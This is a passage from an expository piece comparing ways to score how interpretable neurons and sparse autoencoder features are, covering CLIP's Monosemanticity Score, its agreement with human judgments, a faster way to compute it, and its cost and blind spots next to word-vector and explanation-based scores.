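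In the published results, the ordinary neurons of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had an average score of 0.0135 in every layer tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. It is unlikely that hundreds of neurons are so equally hard to interpret. More likely, they are moderately active on most images, so the formula gives each of them roughly the average similarity of the whole collection. Sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most images, had average scores of up to 0.23 and a maximum of 1.00. The features may well be easier to interpret than the neurons, but the formula probably accounts for part of the gap.

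The level also depends on the image encoder, much as the word2vec score depends on the word vectors. Ordinary CLIP neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a version of CLIP. The best set of autoencoder features averaged about 0.63 with that same CLIP encoder.

Pach and colleagues also compared their measure with human judgments. They showed online workers the 16 top images of two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

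The overall figure somewhat overstates the score's agreement with people, because the researchers included about as many pairs with large differences in score as with small ones, and most pairs of features have smaller differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, which is typical of the autoencoders in the study, agreement on randomly chosen pairs would be about two-thirds. This is similar to the 70% implied by word2vec's agreement with ratings of topic lists, although the tasks are very different. The question also asked people about similarity, which the formula measures, rather than whether they could say what the neuron detects.

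Comparing every pair of images is slow, but the identity that turns an average cosine into the length of a sum works here too. If $h_n$ is the vector of image n, scaled to length 1, the top of the fraction equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\Big\|\sum_n a_n h_n\Big\|^2 - \sum_n a_n^2\Big)$$

so a program needs to go through the images only once. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, used this to cut the calculation for 50,000 images from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds, with exactly the same result.

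The shortcut made the score fast enough to use during training, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained autoencoders to raise it. Most features scored higher afterwards, but because the training directly rewarded the score, the increase was not independent evidence of interpretability. The researchers also measured what share of the images activating a feature belonged to its most common category. In the most successful case, this share rose from 0.152 to 0.723. A word2vec score would be just as easy to build into training, and would then need a similar outside check.

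### Cost, repeatability and blind spots

| Measure | Work required | Same result on repetition? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word2vec cosine of top words | One pass through the documents | Yes, with the same documents and vectors | Meanings that depend on context or grammar |
| Average BPEmb cosine of top tokens | None beyond reading the weights | Yes, with the same vectors | What activates the unit |
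| Explanation scores | Several language-model queries per unit | Often not | Whether the unit reflects learning or just a single token |
| Monosemanticity Score | One pass through the images | Yes, with the same images and encoder | Clear neurons that are active on most images |

The older measures still require less computation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina scored 100 of their sparse model's 40,960 neurons. Computing an average cosine for all of them would take a few seconds, so a researcher could use it to find promising units and then examine only those with the language model. The selection would be biased toward units whose top words resemble one another, and would probably miss the neuron that detects the moral of a story.

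Exact repeatability is a limited advantage, since a measure that counted the letters in the top words would have it too. It would be more informative to apply the test that van der Ben and colleagues ran on explanations, building a separate word list for each unit from each half of the documents and checking whether the same units score highest both times.
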